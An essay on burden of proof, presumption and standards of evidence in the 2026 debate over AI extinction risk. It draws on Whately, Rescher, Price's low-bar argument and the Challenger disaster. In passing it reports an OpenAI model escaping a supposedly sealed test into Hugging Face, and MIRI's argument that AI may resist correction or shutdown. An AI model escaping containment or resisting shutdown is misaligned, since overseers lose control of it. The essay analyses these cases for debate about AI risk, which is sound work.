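# Burden of Proof and the Extraordinary-Claims Rule in Debates about AI Risk

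## What a burden of proof is and what is disputed about AI

The burden of proof in an argument is the duty to give adequate reasons for a claim or else give it up. Courts have formal rules about who carries this duty, but most other debates have none, so people who disagree about a claim often also disagree about who must argue for it. This has happened in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity. People who warn of one want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe, while people who doubt the warnings want proof of the danger. Some of the doubters cite the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular.

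### The dispute of September 2026

The dispute reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are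 gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Critics responded quickly. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, dismissed "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) thought Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, he pointed to an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Ball thought the interviewer should have asked Coxon whether that was all he had. Emily Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI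 could kill us all by 2030*, found Coxon's post vague and without proof, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who wanted "receipts".

Others also wanted proof that AI is safe. Coxon asked researchers at the AI companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". In the same week the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to put "cast-iron guarantees" in place around AI safety, as Fortune (2026) reported. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already told Euronews (2025) that he wanted the companies to prove they can get the yearly risk of losing control of AI down to one in a hundred million. *Shifting the burden of proof*, an essay about safety tests for language models, objects to some testers' habit of treating a model as safe whenever they find no evidence of danger, and proposes that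 the companies should have to prove safety.

Part of the trouble in September was that Coxon had made several claims at once, and his critics wanted proof of different ones. He testified that people inside the companies fear extinction. The evidence for this is good, because he worked there, and Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, confirmed it in public. Even Marcus accepts it as a report of what many people at those companies think. Coxon also accused the companies of acting irresponsibly, and Lorenz wanted documentary evidence of that. Emails or screenshots could largely settle it.

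No screenshot could settle whether AI will kill everyone, because that claim is about systems that do not exist yet. The sincerity of the people who believe it is fairly weak support, though it may not be worthless. Axios thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does, whereas Marcus doubted that their technical skill gives them much insight into how the wider world works. They disagree about how much an insider's opinion should count, which is a separate question from whether insiders are honest.

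### Production, persuasion, presumption and standard

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties, the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Suppose a prosecutor accuses a man of stealing a bicycle. To meet the burden of production, she must present some evidence that he took it, such as a witness. If she has none, the judge ends the case without sending it to the jury. If she has some, she must still meet the burden of persuasion by convincing the jury that he is guilty.

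The same trial illustrates two more terms. A presumption is a claim that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it; here, the jury presumes that the man is innocent. A standard of proof is how strong the reasons must be to meet the burden. In a criminal trial, the standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the bicycle's owner instead sued the man for its price, the owner would usually have to show only that the man more probably than not took it. One witness's testimony might therefore be enough for the owner to win the lawsuit but not enough for a jury to convict the man.

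Public debate has no judge, but the terms still help to sort the complaints. Forlini's objection concerns production, since in her view Coxon offered nothing that anyone could examine. Ball's concerns persuasion, since he grants that Coxon offered the Hugging Face incident but thinks it falls far short. Marcus makes both complaints. He writes that he has never seen anyone from the warning camp explain with any sophistication how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting to kill people to killing everyone. But he then names the best attempt he knows, the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and calls its account of the extinction weak and unconvincing. So he has been given an argument, and it has failed to persuade him. A defender of the book would have to answer his criticisms of it rather than repeat that the argument exists.

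Russell's one in a hundred million is unusual in this debate because it is a numerical standard of proof. Türk's "cast-iron guarantees" sound stricter but leave open what would satisfy him. It is unclear how anyone could show they had met a numerical standard. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI would work against the people who are supposed to control it, and that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Axios makes a similar complaint about the warnings, calling them "impossible to validate or appraise".

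### What "dangerous" and "safe" can mean

*The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, explains why some researchers expect advanced AI to escape human control. Developers train AI systems instead of programming the systems' goals line by line, so a system may end up pursuing goals that nobody intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, which would give such a system a reason to resist correction or shutdown. Since AI progress has no obvious limit at the human level, the system might eventually be capable enough to succeed.

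The catastrophe at issue is usually human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, the risk of which researchers call an existential risk. Even when everyone has this outcome in mind, "AI is dangerous" can mean at least four different things, and "AI is safe" can be a denial of any of them.

| "AI is dangerous" | "AI is safe" |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe is possible. | A catastrophe is impossible. |
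| Its probability is high enough to deserve attention. | Its probability is too low to deserve attention. |
| It is likely. | It is unlikely. |
| It is nearly certain unless development stops. | Development can go on without near-certain catastrophe. |

The easiest danger claim to support is that a catastrophe is possible. It requires only one coherent scenario, with no estimate of its probability. Read strictly, the word "could" in Coxon's post commits AI's builders only to this claim, though he plainly meant readers to infer more.

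Most of the well-known warnings are claims that the risk deserves attention. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence signed by several of the field's most cited scientists, places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority, but gives no probability. Other people give numbers, which researchers have nicknamed "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, and as much as 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said 25%, but his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. These are individual opinions, but AI researchers at large have answered similar questions in surveys.

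The higher the stakes, the smaller the probability that still deserves attention. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, does not know how worried to be, but he notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of the world population of just over eight billion. Someone could accept this calculation and still doubt that anyone knows how to lower the probability.

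"Likely" means more probable than not, so a critic who shows that extinction is unlikely has not refuted Hubinger's published estimate of "more than 10%", which could mean 11%. Hinton has given figures on both sides of 50%. MIRI quotes him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within twenty years, and also as saying, in April 2024, that he actually put the existential threat at more than 50%. In September 2026, he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, as Ball recounts in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

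Yudkowsky and Soares make the claim of near-certainty in the title of their book. MIRI, where both work, says a little more cautiously that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Because that claim is conditional, a person could fully agree with it and still think extinction improbable because they expect governments to step in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for this purpose. Axios quotes two claims of different strength from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that September. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if companies build it without more robust alignment, and he wrote that most people "could" die if that happens.

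For the claims about safety, the order of difficulty runs the other way. To show that catastrophe is impossible, one would have to rule out every way in which it might happen, and a literal reading of "cast-iron guarantees" asks for roughly that. To show that catastrophe is not nearly certain, one believable path to survival will do. Russell's limit belongs with the claim that the probability is too low to deserve attention, and it is a long way from Hubinger's estimate. A 10% chance over a decade comes to about 1% a year, or a million times the yearly risk that Russell would accept. (Russell was talking about loss of control and Hubinger about extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

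Carl Franzen (2026) argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that humanity is fairly safe from AI itself, because any AI powerful enough to threaten us would also be intelligent enough to value our existence. If he is wrong about that, he argues, people could fight back with other AI systems of similar power. He worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. Like Hubinger's estimate, his argument is a prediction about minds that nobody has built, and he needs some reason to think that intelligence brings goodwill.

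Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 10% can consistently say that AI is dangerous and that humanity will probably survive it, because a small probability can deserve attention. Marcus's headline states that AI is *not going to* kill everyone by 2030, but Coxon had not predicted that it would. In the article itself, Marcus does contradict the warnings by telling readers that they need not worry about the scenario at all.

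The meaning of "AI" also varies. Axios stresses that the warnings concern future systems able to improve themselves, and that nobody is describing today's models as an imminent threat of this kind. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances but keep what they call "current, safe AI applications". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport does not believe that agents built on language models (programs that repeatedly prompt a model for the next action and carry it out) can become superintelligent on their own or threaten human existence. Yet he thinks that one kind of agent, equipped with hacking tools and left to run for days without supervision, is hazardous enough that companies should stop racing to make it more powerful. Newport wants much of what Coxon wants despite rejecting the extinction claim, so refuting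 that claim would not end the argument about what the companies should do.

### Priors and likelihood ratios

Two ideas from probability theory help describe how evidence affects the probability of claims like these. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before counting the evidence. A likelihood ratio measures the evidence by how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

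Take a medical test for a disease that 1% of people have. The test comes back positive for 90% of those who have the disease and for 9% of those who do not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90 to 9, or 10. Now test a thousand people. Ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive too. Only nine of the 98 or so positive results are correct, which means that a person with a positive result has roughly a 9% chance of being ill. In odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

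odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For the disease, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 10 gives odds of 10 to 99. If a patient already had symptoms that raised the prior to 10%, the same positive result would bring the probability to about 53%. The test is equally good in both cases, but the conclusions differ because the prior probabilities are different.

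The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face incident. Forlini saw it as a tangible example of how AI can go rogue. Ball reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that the break-in was possible because OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. If such a careless set-up would probably have led to a break-in whether or not future AI is controllable, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the incident should change few minds about extinction. If a controllable technology would seldom break out even in that set-up, the ratio is higher. Two people who agree on the ratio could still disagree widely about the risk because their priors differ. Hubinger's post gave a final probability without a prior or a likelihood ratio, so his readers could not tell whether he had started from a high prior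 or had seen strong evidence.

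## Settling whether the question is what to believe or what to do

A reader who accepts Hubinger's estimate that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years still has to decide whether to support a treaty, fund more safety research or do nothing. The estimate alone does not determine her choice, since a neighbour who puts the risk at 1% might want the treaty more than she does. So the first thing to find out about an argument over AI risk is whether one side wants the other to believe something or to do something.

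Someone who wants others to believe a claim has an epistemic burden, the duty to show that it is true or probable. Someone who wants others to act, or to refrain from acting, while the facts are unsettled has a practical burden, the duty to show that doing so makes sense given what people know and what they stand to lose. Hubinger took on an epistemic burden when he published his estimate, and Scher and colleagues took on a practical one when they proposed a treaty. Coxon took on both, because he warned of extinction and urged researchers to think again before training a superintelligence. A critic who asks Coxon for proof could be objecting to either the prediction or the advice, and each objection needs a different answer.

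### Presumptions for belief and for action

Nicholas Rescher (2006), in *Cognitive Presumption and Truth*, divides presumptions in the same way. People use cognitive presumptions to answer questions and fill gaps in their information, and practical presumptions to guide decisions. A traveller who reads a departure time on a station board makes a cognitive presumption that the board is right, until something contradicts it. One of Rescher's examples of a practical presumption is the legal presumption that a person who has been missing for a long time is dead. The heirs cannot wait forever, so the court can distribute the estate without being certain that the person has died.

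Presumption has been tied to the burden of proof at least since the rhetorician Richard Whately, but the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit worked out the practical kind in most detail, in "On Presumption" (1983). As Godden and Walton (2007) explain in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, she thought that a presumption rule links a fact that raises the presumption, such as that a man has been missing for many years, to a presumed fact, such as that he is dead. Given the first fact, the rule lets a court conclude that the man is *presumed* dead, which is weaker than concluding that he is dead. She wrote that such rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". They allow for exceptions, so the presumption falls if the man turns up alive.

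Ullmann-Margalit's rules are for people who lack clear information and must settle the matter anyway. A neighbour who is merely curious about the missing man can say she does not know. Similarly, a journalist can suspend judgement about extinction from AI indefinitely, but a minister who must permit or forbid a new AI system by Friday cannot, because failing to decide also has consequences.

The need to decide does not determine which way to decide. Ullmann-Margalit therefore asked for a separate epistemic, moral or procedural justification for each presumption. In the AI debate, someone who wants to halt development and someone who wants to speed it up before a rival country does can both argue that "we cannot wait for certainty". Each still has to explain why people should proceed on one assumption and not the other.

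AI companies have already acted on something like a practical presumption. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how several developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had not shown that the models gave dangerous help, but they released them with additional safeguards. They had to decide how to release the models, and unnecessary safeguards would do far less harm than a weapon.

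*Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, a paper in *Informal Logic*, objects to applying this vocabulary to decisions at all. It argues, against Douglas Walton's account of practical reasoning, that a burden that shifts back and forth suits a dispute about a proposition, whereas people who deliberate are discussing a proposal. For example, a pause in AI training might lower the risk of catastrophe and also delay new medicines, and proving the first would not refute the second. People who propose a pause still have to give reasons for it, but they can meet their burden by showing that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, even if some objections to it remain true.

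### A 2% chance of catastrophe

Suppose an adviser tells a government that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of harm, in whatever measure the government uses. She recommends a precaution that would prevent it but would itself do 1 unit of harm. She thinks the catastrophe is unlikely, so a critic who says "it probably won't happen" agrees with her. But 2% of 1,000 is 20, so the government would be accepting 1 unit of harm to avoid an expected 20.

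To defeat her recommendation, the critic would have to argue that the true chance is far below 2%, that the precaution costs much more than she thinks, or that it would not work. A precaution that left the chance of catastrophe at 2% would waste the government's unit, however terrible the catastrophe. Marcus told his readers that they need not worry about extinction from AI. On this reasoning, he has to show more than that extinction is improbable, because people sensibly insure against many improbable things.

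### Price's argument for a low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2024) turns this thought into an argument about who has to prove what. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is defending a field he helped to lead. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks this principle is obvious but easily forgotten because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he offers his title as one.

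Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that familiar institutions already work this way. Emergency-room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts make the opposite choice, letting some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent people. Price concludes from such cases that when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too.

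His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Cold weather the night before had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen this. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned managers in a memo six months earlier that people could die. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. After one NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, the managers overruled their engineers.

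Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials treated launching as the default and expected engineers to justify a delay. They should have required a strong case for launching, because a mistaken launch could do far more harm than a mistaken delay. NASA's management told the commission that investigated the accident that it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman reported that engineers he surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Even an engineer who believed the higher figure could have expected the launch to succeed and still wanted to fix the seals first.

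Price admits that AI differs from the *Challenger* case in some ways. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the system whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody at the time of writing was about to launch an artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities on a wide range of tasks). NASA also had institutions for assessing warnings, although they failed, and AI had none with comparable authority. Price still thinks caution matters more for AI, because *Challenger* carried seven people and extinction would kill eight billion. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. That limit is hard to apply because he does not say whether a flight corresponds to one training run, one model or a year of AI use.

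Price's essay criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, in which the editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called warnings of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from real problems. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price says he is not taking a side on whether the risk is real. He calls the editors' dismissiveness "little short of reckless" and argues that they could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of scientists such as Russell, certainly not with the confidence that so large a risk requires.

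The editors were also giving practical advice. Even if the risk of extinction is real, they could have a point if talking about it takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. Price replies that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that limited time and money are a reason to study them together. That seems sensible, but he gives no evidence on how much attention one takes from the other.

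Price derives unequal burdens of proof from the principle. Wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do so much harm that people who want to set the concern aside need an exceedingly strong case, while people who want others to take it seriously need only a much weaker one. He thinks anyone who calls this unfair has not understood risk management.

One objection is that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities, while nobody has them for AI. Price answers that the difference is one of degree. No large statistical trials supported the *Challenger* warning either, and risk managers often have to work with imprecise, disputed expert estimates. When doing nothing is an option, refusing to estimate is still a choice. This is a good answer to people who want to postpone every decision until the numbers are firm. It is a weaker answer to Ball, who thought Hubinger's number seemed plucked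 out of thin air. Some rough estimates are better supported than others, and a precaution that makes sense at 10% may not make sense at 0.01%.

The other objection, Pascal's mugging, is named after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over a wallet. If a tiny probability matters whenever the stakes are large enough, it seems that the victim should pay, and that anyone with a frightening enough story could forbid almost any activity. Price calls this a reasonable point, but says that any practical response will have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are in any case far from tiny. But a mugger can claim a 10% chance as easily as a tiny one. The AI researchers must differ from him in having some evidence or relevant knowledge behind their figures. So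 people who warn of extinction still have to meet a standard of evidence, though it can be a low one.

### What a low bar permits

Taking a risk seriously requires little effort. Governments can monitor it, researchers can study it and journal editors can refrain from mocking it, and even a small chance of catastrophe would justify that effort. Price recommends something similarly modest, a research community that includes people working on both short-term and long-term risks. He does not argue for any particular law or for a halt to AI development.

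People who want precautions that demand large sacrifices have to show more than how bad the catastrophe would be. Advocates of a halt, for example, need to show that it would lower the risk enough to justify what everyone would give up. In the *Challenger* case the remedy was plain, because NASA could have waited for warmer weather. But people disagree about whether a halt would make AI safer, and some opponents fear that the most careful developers would stop while the least careful carried on.

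This fear creates a difficulty for the low-bar argument. If a badly designed halt could itself lead to catastrophe, then by the same principle, people must take that possibility seriously too. With an enormous possible loss on each side, the principle no longer favours either policy, and people have to compare probabilities again. But opponents of a halt have to support their scenario just as its advocates do, because a merely imagined catastrophe should not cancel one for which there is evidence.

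Price's argument also does not settle what to believe about the risk. The presumption of innocence governs how a court treats a defendant, but it is not evidence that he is innocent. Likewise, the size of a possible loss can be a reason to prepare for it without making it more probable. If an AI researcher studies the question carefully and puts the chance of extinction at 0.5%, she may be right, and the argument does not require her to raise her estimate. Price advises scepticism towards people who are "overly dismissive" of the risk, even when they are experts. His principle supports this advice if he means that governments should not abandon precautions on those people's word alone, but it does not support the stronger claim that their estimates are too low.

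Belief and action are harder to separate when a scientist speaks in public. Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of being wrong. A scientist who announces that AI poses no danger knows that people may act on her words, so she ought to be surer of them than of a private guess. She could avoid much of the problem by stating how probable she thinks the danger is and how confident she is in that estimate.

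### Where optimists and pessimists disagree

Better forecasts would not bring the two sides together if they mostly disagreed about how bad extinction would be. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where the arguments diverge, using nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives.

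Language models did most of the analysis. They first summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects. Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, then separately broke each summary into conclusions and supporting premises, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. When a guest skipped a step, the models added the premise that the argument seemed to need. The researchers ended up with 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.

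Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, including 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic arguments. The researchers paired the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones and had the models look for claims that could not both be true. They counted a disagreement as a root if it did not depend on any others. The table compares the types of premise people used with the types on which they fundamentally disagreed. Definitions make up the small remainder.

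| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Claims about causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, far more than their share of the premises. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair, since both treat human extinction as unacceptable but predict different things. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure. Each needs to give the other reasons for his predictions, and accusing the other of not caring about human survival would not help much.

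By contrast, more data on loneliness would do little to settle the disagreement about AI companions between Eugenia Kuyda, who builds them, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda told Fridman that the companions can reduce loneliness, while Huberman said that he preferred real human interaction. Koçak and colleagues note that he did not dispute the benefits she had measured.

Pessimists also gave slightly longer arguments. Across all the AI topics in the study, pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, which would make sense if they thought the burden of proof was theirs. Catastrophe may also take more steps to explain. The gap is less than half a premise, and more premises don't make an argument better, since each one the conclusion needs is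 another that could be false.

The data all come from one podcast, whose host chose and questioned the guests, so the percentages may not hold for AI researchers or the public. The models also inferred at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so the finding that values matter less depends partly on how accurately the models inferred them. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning from thirty summaries and accepted 196 without reservation. This suggests that the extraction was reliable, but the later step of comparing thousands of pairs of arguments could have introduced other errors. Koçak and colleagues cite one source of outside support, a project led by Josh Rosenberg in which opposing experts discussed AI risk for months. That project also found that the experts differed mainly over causes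 and forecasts, and their views converged little.

Even if the result holds, people who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about what to give up to avoid it. Two people could both put the risk at 2% and still disagree about a pause, because one cares more about the patients who would wait longer for new medicines. A study of arguments that are mainly about what AI will do could easily miss that kind of disagreement.

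### Acting before the evidence is in

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues call the problem governments face here the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to gather and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, and the dilemma by itself does not support any.

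In July 2026, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations described the problem more one-sidedly. It warned that governments waiting for clear evidence may get it only after their chance to act has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, so the panel's statement is not fully independent of that report's. The warning omits the danger of acting too early, which matters most for measures that are hard to undo. A government can drop a reporting requirement that proves useless, but repealing a rule that drove an industry abroad may not bring the industry back.

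The dilemma arises for action much more than for belief. Someone with no decision to make usually loses little by keeping an open mind until more evidence arrives. A government that waits leaves current policy in place, and those who advise waiting have a practical burden too. They should be able to say what evidence they expect, when, and why the delay is worth the risk. Otherwise, a call for "evidence-based policy" can become a way to delay indefinitely.

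A company could also decide to act early. Suppose an AI developer's safety policy sets a risk threshold for AI greatly speeding up the company's own research, and either observing the speed-up or expecting it is enough to meet the threshold. The company then announces that it has met the threshold because it expects its next models to cause the speed-up, though its current ones have not.

The company in the example has a rule for deciding when to treat the risk as present. If it were making a claim about current models, a critic could fairly object that it had declared a danger before seeing it, but it makes no such claim. A rule that waited for an observed speed-up could leave the company's precautions lagging behind what they were meant to control. The company would still owe reasons for its forecast and for whatever it did in response. Outsiders would have good reason to ask for the evidence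 behind the forecast, since the company might also want investors to believe that its research is about to speed up.

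## Choosing a rule for who must argue first

Suppose an engineer at an AI company, the builder, says, "We should build this system," and a colleague, the warner, replies, "This system could kill people." Neither has given a reason yet, and each thinks the other should go first. Philosophers and rhetoricians have proposed several rules that could settle who should, but the rules give different answers.

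### Favouring what already exists

The best-known rule comes from Richard Whately, an Oxford logician who became Archbishop of Dublin. His textbook *Elements of Rhetoric* appeared in 1828, and he added a discussion of presumption to the third edition in 1830. He thought the presumption favours whatever already exists. Since a change is not good in itself, he reasoned, "he who demands change should show cause for it".

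His examples include the presumptions that a defendant is innocent and that people have a right to the property they possess. He also recognised a presumption in favour of every existing institution and against any opinion that contradicts the prevailing one. In each case, whoever challenges the existing position has to give a reason for changing it.

Whately, as quoted by Godden and Walton, said that a presumption in favour of a claim is not "a preponderance of probability" in its favour. So even if the warner's fear is unusual and Whately's rule requires her to defend it, the builder cannot use the rule as evidence that the system is harmless, just as a defendant cannot use the presumption of innocence as evidence that he is innocent.

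In *The Ordinary Practice of Presuming and Presumption* (2002), the communication scholar Fred Kauffeld illustrates the rule with a ban on testing nuclear weapons. If the ban is already national policy, its supporters may presume that it is satisfactory, though perhaps not the best policy, and people who want to lift it must argue. If the country has been testing weapons all along, supporters of a ban must argue instead, even if the case for a ban is just as good.

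Whately recognized that presumptions can conflict. He thought someone who wants to remove an old restriction faces the presumption against change, but can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is necessary. He also thought people should presume that eminent experts are right about their own subject, and also that experts are biased towards whatever makes them look superior to others. Both sides of the AI debate could use these presumptions about experts. The researchers who warn of extinction know the technology well, but they may also be flattered by the idea that they are building something powerful enough to end the world.

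Whately offered little beyond common sense for deciding which presumption wins. The logician Alfred Sidgwick complained in 1884 that a court can lay down what counts as a fair presumption, but no one has that authority in ordinary argument. He suspected that a presumption for existing beliefs might be no more than an appeal to popularity. Walton (2008) notes in *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence* that other critics thought Whately, an archbishop, was pleading for his own church when he favoured existing institutions. Sidgwick concluded that outside institutions such as courts, a demand for proof is a request for a favour. Anyone may refuse it, and the only penalty is that inquiring listeners remain unconvinced.

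Some later readers of Whately held that the presumption depends on what the audience already accepts. *The Play of Presumption* (2002) gives the example of a student who disputes a grade. The presumption lies with the professor because people generally accept a professor's authority over grades. Kauffeld (1997), in *Commentary on Thomson*, objects that this view confuses a duty to argue with a need to argue in order to persuade. A lecturer who wants a reluctant student to choose mathematics over art will need good reasons, but she has no obligation to produce them. By the same reasoning, if everyone at the company finds the warner's fear strange, she may have to work harder than the builder to persuade them, but she has no greater duty to argue.

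### Whoever asserts must prove

A more familiar rule is that whoever asserts must prove. In one of George Berkeley's dialogues, a character named Hylas cannot defend his belief in matter but says he will keep it until someone gives him good reasons to stop. His opponent, Philonous, replies that the proof should lie "on him who has the affirmative". Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, use the exchange to show how naturally people assume that one side must have the burden, even when they disagree about which.

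Without the maxim, people could make as many claims as they liked and leave everyone else to refute them. But "the affirmative" is easy to manipulate, because almost any denial can be reworded as an assertion. For example, "this system is not dangerous" can become "this system is safe", which means much the same thing. If the burden depended on grammar, speakers could avoid it by rephrasing their claims.

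A better version of the maxim requires anyone who claims that something is or is not the case to defend that claim. It exempts only a person who doubts a claim without asserting the opposite. Because the builder and the warner have both made claims, each must defend their own, and the maxim no longer determines who goes first.

Kauffeld doubts that even this version holds in ordinary conversation. A teacher who tells her class that she has always taken marks off late essays should be telling the truth and have grounds for what she says. But if a student asks her to prove it, she can reasonably answer, "Believe me." In *Burdens of proof and the case for unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013) similarly distinguish an attitudinal burden, which is the requirement to have enough evidence for a claim, from a dialectical burden, which arises in discussion with others.

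The distinction matters for people who work inside AI companies. Suppose an employee who warns of a risk has seen alarming test results but has signed an agreement not to disclose them. She has good evidence for her claim, so she can reasonably believe it. Her listeners have only her word, so it may be reasonable for them not to believe her.

### Favouring the plausible and the normal

Rescher, who separated cognitive presumptions from practical ones, also has a general theory of presumption. As Walton explains it, a presumption follows a rule of the form "when this condition holds, maintain this claim unless evidence against it turns up." The traveller who trusts the station board follows such a rule. Philosophers call these rules defeasible, meaning that new information can override them.

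Rescher allows people to base a presumption on an agreement between the parties or on an authoritative source. Otherwise, the presumption generally favours the most plausible of the available claims, and plausibility often depends on what normally happens. His theory therefore differs from Whately's when something is well established but no longer plausible. An old medical treatment might keep its presumption under Whately's theory simply because doctors still use it, but lose it under Rescher's once patients normally recover just as well without the treatment.

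This rule saves a lot of work in familiar situations. It is less helpful with a new kind of machine, because the builder and the person warning about it can choose different comparisons. The builder may point out that software projects hardly ever kill anyone, which is a good comparison if the system is another customer-service chatbot. But if the company means it to outperform every human expert, earlier software is a poor guide, and the two sides have to argue about what the system resembles before they can apply the rule.

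### What the speaker is doing

Kauffeld himself thinks people take on burdens through speech acts, the things they do by speaking, such as accusing, proposing or warning. In *Presumptions and the Distribution of Argumentative Burdens* (1997), he argues that accusers and proposers have different duties, and warns against hastily applying legal presumptions to debates about future policy.

Kauffeld and Goodwin (2022), in *Two Views of Speech Acts*, analyze accusation. Suppose Smith tells Jones, "You broke Aunt Maude's lamp." For this to be an accusation, she must state flatly that he did it, imply that it was wrong, and openly want an answer. She thereby takes responsibility for having made a reasonable effort to find out the truth. Jones then has a duty, even if he is innocent, to explain whatever made it look as though he had broken the lamp.

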